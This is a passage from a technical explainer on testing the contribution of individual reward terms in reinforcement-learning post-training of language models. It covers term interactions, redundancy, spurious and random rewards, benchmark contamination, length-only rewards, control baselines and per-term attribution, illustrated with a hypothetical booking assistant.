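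How much credit each term should get depends on whether the other is present. Adding execution lowered the overall score by 2.57 points without the schema term and raised it by 27.29 points with it. Adding the schema term raised the score by 5.13 points without execution and by 34.99 points with it. The full reward scored 29.86 points above the 68.71 per cent expected if the two effects simply added up.

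Shapley values would split the total gain of 32.42 points into 12.36 for execution and 20.06 for the schema term, but neither number predicts what happens when a designer adds or removes a term. Someone who read that execution was worth 12 points might add it to a reward without schema checks and make the agent worse.

The interaction is far larger than the likely sampling error in the overall scores, but Kulkarni and colleagues report no repeated training runs for the ablation. Judging from the published percentages, the test set probably had only about ten questions each at five and six steps. Kulkarni and colleagues used a single model size and tested these combinations only on DepthBench. On BFCL v3, a separate function-calling benchmark, the model trained with the full reward scored 68.92 per cent, compared with 66.30 for format and answer alone and 64.31 for the untrained model. They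 conclude that all the terms are necessary, but they never removed the format or answer term.

### Terms that cover for each other

Two terms can also encourage the same behaviour. If the designer removes either one, the other still encourages it, so a leave-one-out ablation makes both look useless.

Suppose the booking assistant has two courtesy judges, each with a weight of 0.25, instead of one with a weight of 0.5. Each judge gives the same scores as before, 0.7 for a proper booking and 0.1 for a curt one.

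| Reward | A: books properly | D: books curtly | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both judges | 1.05 | 0.85 | A |
| Without the first judge | 0.875 | 0.825 | A |
| Without the second judge | 0.875 | 0.825 | A |
| Without either judge | 0.70 | 0.80 | D |

Proper booking still scores highest after one judge is removed, even with the other two behaviours included. If callers rate a proper booking at 90 and a curt one at 60, removing either judge alone doesn't change the rating, but removing both lowers it by 30 points. A designer who deleted every term with no measured effect would end up with a rude assistant. In *TIER*, by contrast, the losses from removing each term separately add up to almost twice the joint gain.

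The rewards in the table show the risk before it appears in the behaviour. Proper booking leads by 0.20 with both judges but by only 0.05 with one, and a small change elsewhere in the reward could then reverse the order.

To look for redundancy, the designer can calculate how strongly each pair of terms correlates within groups of rollouts, then run ablations that remove both terms of the most strongly correlated pairs. Five terms make only ten pairs, so the designer could also test them all. Correlations from the untrained model are only a guide, because terms that rise together before training may stop doing so as the model trains.

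### Behaviour the model already had

A reward term may draw out an ability that the model had before training. When Kulkarni and colleagues put three worked examples in the untrained model's prompt, its accuracy on DepthBench rose from 35.51 to 79.56 per cent, about 70 per cent of the improvement from training with the full reward. The agent trained with only the format and answer rewards scored lower than the untrained model with examples.

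*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) links the success of RL post-training to whether the starting model already assigns enough probability to the desired behaviour. This makes sense because the algorithm can only reinforce rollouts the model produces.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on rewards that had little or nothing to do with correct answers, then tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The table combines figures from the paper's first version and the later revision.

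| Reward | Gain on MATH-500, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| A chosen set of incorrect answers | 24.1 |
| Random | 21.4 |
| Correct format only | 13.8 |

A random reward carries no information about which answers are right, yet it produced a larger gain than the format reward. The format result alone therefore doesn't show that the format term taught the model mathematics. Shao and colleagues also found that these rewards often failed to improve other model families, such as Llama3 and OLMo2.

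They attribute the gains to the Qwen model's existing tendency to write its reasoning as computer code without running the code. The share of answers in this style rose from 65 per cent to over 90 per cent, and the style was associated with better results for this model.

To explain why a random reward would encourage a particular style, Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far an update can move each token's probability, usually to within 20 per cent of its old value. With random rewards, the pushes up and down cancel on average, but clipping can upset this balance. A token with a probability of 0.5 can reach both its limits, 0.4 and 0.6, but a token with a probability of 0.85 can't reach its upper limit, which would be 1.02. Clipping therefore counteracts large falls in the second token's probability but never large rises, which favours what the model was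 already likely to write.

### Had the model seen the test?

Another explanation is contamination, meaning that the test problems were in the model's training data. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word for 54.6 per cent of the problems, and Llama3.1-8B did so for 3.8 per cent. On a newer benchmark, neither model completed any problem word for word.

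Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems that could not have been in the training data. Rewarding accurate answers steadily improved the model's performance, while random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain. Rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined performance. The researchers conclude that random rewards had led the model to retrieve memorised answers.

Some of the gain may also come from underestimating the starting model. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's chat template, the standard layout around each question, sharply lowered the untrained base model's scores. In a review of seven papers, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found that most had reported starting scores well below those from official or standardised evaluations. In some cases, the trained model did worse than a properly tested untrained one. In a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*,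 Shao's team found that a meaningless prompt raised Qwen's MATH-500 score by 19.4 per cent over the default prompt, without any training.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute both clipping and contamination as explanations. In their experiments with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, random rewards often improved accuracy when they turned clipping off, and accuracy could fall when they left it on. They also calculate that the ordinary part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This calculation is weaker evidence than the experiments, because large random changes tend to cancel out over many updates, while small consistent ones accumulate.

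Chen and colleagues found that random rewards also improved a distilled Llama model (one trained on a stronger model's answers), but did less for a smaller Qwen model that may also have been contaminated. Contamination alone therefore doesn't guarantee a gain. It could still explain the Llama result, however, because the researchers acknowledge that this model's base and teacher models both showed signs of contamination.

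Their own explanation is that random rewards do less damage to stronger models. Suppose a group has G answers, of which c are correct. A perfect reward would give the correct answers a combined push, before dividing by the standard deviation, of

c(G − c)/G

Chen and colleagues prove that random rewards lose exactly this amount on average. With 16 answers, the loss is 4 when 8 are correct and 1.75 when 14 are correct. The loss equals the whole useful signal, so the average push towards correct answers is zero however accurate the model is. The formula may help explain why training is steadier for accurate models, but it does not explain why their accuracy rises.

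### The same random reward at different starting points

The newest experiments more clearly separate the effect of the starting model from the effect of the reward. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) took checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B from different stages of its original training and trained each one on newly generated arithmetic problems, with either correct or random rewards.

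| Checkpoint | Average gain, correct reward | Average gain, random reward |
|---|---|---|
| Early in pre-training | 0.4 points | 0.5 points |
| End of pre-training | 79.5 points | 4.3 points |
| Start of mid-training | not given here | 26.8 points |

Mid-training is a later stage that uses more selective and task-focused data. Across twelve mid-training checkpoints, the average effect of a random reward ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three. The eight runs behind the 26.8-point average varied widely. Four of them rose from 13.5 per cent to between 59.0 and 77.5 per cent, and they account for most of the gain.

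In another experiment, Mao and colleagues trained two checkpoints on the same saved rollouts with the same random rewards. When the rollouts came from the later checkpoint, the earlier checkpoint gained 2.9 points on average and the later one gained 13.7. The quality of the rollouts can't explain this difference, because both checkpoints trained on the same ones.

The instruction in the prompt also mattered. Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens and trained a mid-training checkpoint that started at 20.5 per cent. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best of 32 runs reached 68.5 per cent. Without the instruction, every evaluation stayed between 14.5 and 23 per cent.

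Models can't have memorised the answers to new problems, so contamination can't explain all gains from random rewards. The models may still be familiar with the type of problem from their mid-training data. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, considers the cause unsettled because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. Whatever the cause, a higher score after training in an ablation is not enough to show that the content of the reward produced it.

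### Training on length alone

Chat assistants provided an earlier example of a trivial reward that worked suspiciously well. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, compared ordinary preference training with training on length alone, using Llama models with 7 billion parameters. The length reward was

R = 1 − |length/L − 1|

where L is a target length. An answer of exactly that length earns 1, and one of half that length earns 0.5. Both methods also used a KL penalty.

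The table shows how often simulated judges preferred the trained model's answers to those of the model before reinforcement learning. The last column comes from comparing answers of similar length before and after ordinary training.

| Task | Learned reward | Length alone | Length without KL penalty | Share of learned-reward gain not due to longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions (WebGPT) | 58% | 56% | 53% | 2.0% |
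| Technical questions (Stack) | 58% | 59% | 58% | 53.4% |
| Conversation (RLCD) | 63% | 64% | 51% | 27.2% |

A reward based only on word count reproduced most or all of the gain in preference from the learned reward, so this test does not show that the learned reward taught helpfulness.

Training on length changed more than the length of the answers, so the result doesn't mean that the judges simply liked longer ones. On the general questions, the length-trained model averaged 118 tokens and won 56 per cent of comparisons. When Singhal and colleagues took the longest of eight answers from the original model, the average was 141 tokens but the win rate was only 48 per cent. The "length alone" reward also included a KL penalty, which seems to have helped on two of the three tasks, perhaps because it discouraged padding and repetition. Removing the penalty eliminated nearly all the gain in conversation.

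Length is also a realistic example of redundancy. Within batches, the learned rewards correlated with length at 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 on the three tasks. If a designer added a length bonus to such a reward and later removed the bonus, answers might stay long because the learned reward would still tend to be higher for longer answers.

These findings apply to the small open reward models of 2023, and the simulated judges may have had their own bias towards length. But in Kim and Seo's later experiments, training on length alone failed to raise the score of a much larger reward model. Length is still a necessary control, but the 2023 results don't show that preference training in general teaches only length.

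### Two controls

These studies suggest two controls for any ablation. One is a random reward, which measures how much the score changes when the reward carries no information about the task. The other is a reward for a trivial feature, such as length, correct format or a tool call that runs. A summary of the ICML 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends such baselines and testing several model families.

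The controls are useful only if the designer has tested the starting model fairly, with a suitable prompt, a long enough output limit and perhaps a few worked examples. Otherwise, a model that has only learned the answer format can appear to have learned the task.

The designer can test one term in a larger reward by shuffling its scores among the rollouts in each group. For example, if four calls have courtesy scores of 0.7, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.1, the designer reassigns those four scores to the calls at random. The term keeps its mean and standard deviation, but its scores no longer reflect how courteous each call was. Shuffling avoids the change of scale that deleting the term would cause, but it adds noise, so training may do worse than it would without the term.

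| Comparison | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Full reward against one term deleted | Whether including the term helps |
| Full reward against the term shuffled | Whether its scores for particular rollouts matter |
| Full reward against an entirely random reward | Whether the reward as a whole adds anything to the effects of training |
| Full reward against a trivial feature | Whether something simpler does as well |

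The random-reward control needs several runs. If half of random-reward runs improve greatly, as happened at one of Mao and colleagues' checkpoints, there is a one-in-eight chance that none of three control runs will show the effect.

Subtracting the control's gain from the full gain can also mislead. Training with correct rewards gained 29.1 points on MATH-500, 7.7 more than training with random rewards. This shows only that most of a gain this large could occur without information about correctness. Correctness may still account for more than 7.7 of the points, because correct rewards might have produced the rest by themselves, through a different mechanism.

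### Needed to learn, or needed to keep

A standard ablation removes a reward term from the start of training, so it doesn't show whether the agent needs the term only while learning a behaviour or also afterwards. To find out, the designer can train with the full reward until the behaviour is stable, save a checkpoint, and continue from it with two sets of runs, one with the full reward and one without the term, for the same number of steps. The designer then compares both sets with runs that never had the term.

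| Runs that never had the term | Runs that lose it midway | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Don't learn the behaviour | Keep it | Needed to learn it |
| Don't learn the behaviour | Lose it | Needed to learn and keep it |
| Learn the behaviour | Keep it | Not needed with these other terms |
| Learn the behaviour | Lose it | Unclear; the change of reward may have disturbed training |

The reward formula can help predict what happens when a term is removed after training. A potential-based bonus doesn't change which policy is best, so an agent that has already found that policy should have no incentive to leave it when the bonus stops. The schema and execution terms in *TIER* may also be needed mainly for learning. Once the agent answers six-step questions correctly, it will usually lose the answer reward anyway if a call is malformed or fails. To test this, Kulkarni and colleagues would have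 to switch a fully trained agent to the format and answer terms alone. They removed terms from the start of training, as did Abdelaziz and colleagues and Shi and colleagues.

The booking assistant, by contrast, earns more reward for a curt booking than for a proper one once the courtesy term is removed, so further training would favour rudeness. This change could take a long time to appear. If the trained assistant is curt on one call in 1,000, only about 0.8 per cent of groups of eight calls will contain a curt one, and the algorithm has no curt call to reinforce in the rest. After a short test, the designer might therefore conclude that courtesy lasts without the term, when the agent has not yet tried being curt. The designer can check by making the agent's outputs more varied during the test.

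Wang, Chen and colleagues' discount for nearly saturated terms and Moskovitz and colleagues' constrained training both reduce a term's weight as the agent improves. If the weight stays at or near zero for many steps and the behaviour doesn't get worse, the other terms or the policy's own stability are probably sustaining the behaviour. But both methods restore the weight when the score falls, so they don't cleanly test what happens when the term is removed permanently.

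Keeping a term doesn't guarantee that the agent will keep the behaviour either. Tyagi and colleagues' speech model became worse at talking through backchannels during further training, even though the reward still included terms for it.

The length of the training run also matters. When Kulkarni and colleagues trained with the full reward under standard GRPO, the reward stayed between about 0.72 and 0.75 from step 100 to step 350, then rose sharply after step 400. A comparison at step 350 would have missed most of the improvement. Their main ablation used a different version of GRPO that improved more steadily, but training with a reduced reward might also produce a late rise that a short run would miss.

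### Explaining a choice without retraining

Retraining takes a lot of compute, so researchers also look for ways to trace behaviour to individual terms in a single run. One approach estimates the future value of each term separately. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019) developed it in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*. For an action a in a situation s, the total expected future reward is

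Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + ... + Qₙ(s, a)

where Qₖ is the expected future reward from term k if the agent takes that action and then follows its policy. The agent chooses by the total, but the separate values show what it expects to gain or lose on each term.

Suppose the booking assistant can either confirm a date or book at once. The values below are made up and include the weights.

| Term | Confirm first | Book at once | Difference |
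|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.97 | 0.85 | +0.12 |
| Turn penalty | −0.30 | −0.20 | −0.10 |
| Courtesy | 0.35 | 0.30 | +0.05 |
| **Total** | **1.02** | **0.95** | **+0.07** |

Confirming scores 0.07 higher. Juozapaitis and colleagues shorten such explanations by finding the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. Here the advantage in success is enough, because it is 0.12 and the disadvantages total 0.10.

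Models trained with GRPO usually have no network that estimates these values. For a particular choice, a designer can instead run the policy many times from each option and average each reward term's score. This also avoids errors in a learned value estimate, though detecting small differences may require hundreds of rollouts.

A value decomposition explains why a trained agent scores one action higher than another, but not how the agent learned to do so. With potential-based shaping, for example, whichever action the agent takes in state s, the discounted future bonuses add up to −φ(s), where φ is the potential function. The bonus therefore doesn't affect the difference in value between actions. Yet an agent with a sparse main reward might never have learned the task without it. An ablation could then correctly find that the bonus was essential for learning, even though a value decomposition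 would correctly give it no role in the final choices.

Per-term gradients come closer to the learning process, because they split each update into the parts that came from different terms. Before clipping and any KL penalty, GRPO's advantage is

A = Σ wₖ(rₖ − group mean of rₖ) / group standard deviation of R

so each term has its own share of the advantage and its own share of the update. In the group of four booking calls, the curt booking's advantage of +0.61 consists of +0.77 from success, +0.58 from the turn penalty and −0.73 from courtesy, after rounding. Courtesy is pushing against the curt call, but the other two terms outweigh it. If the gradients of two terms often point in opposite directions, the designer has found a conflict without training a second model.

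Even a complete record of these shares describes only the run that took place. Removing a term would change the policy after the first few updates, which would change the rollouts and then the gradients of all the other terms. In *TIER*, the answer term can't distinguish between rollouts for a six-step question until one of them is correct. After that, it has the largest weight and may contribute most of the gradient. Summing the gradients could therefore give the answer term most of the credit, even though the agent trained without the schema term answered no six-step questions.
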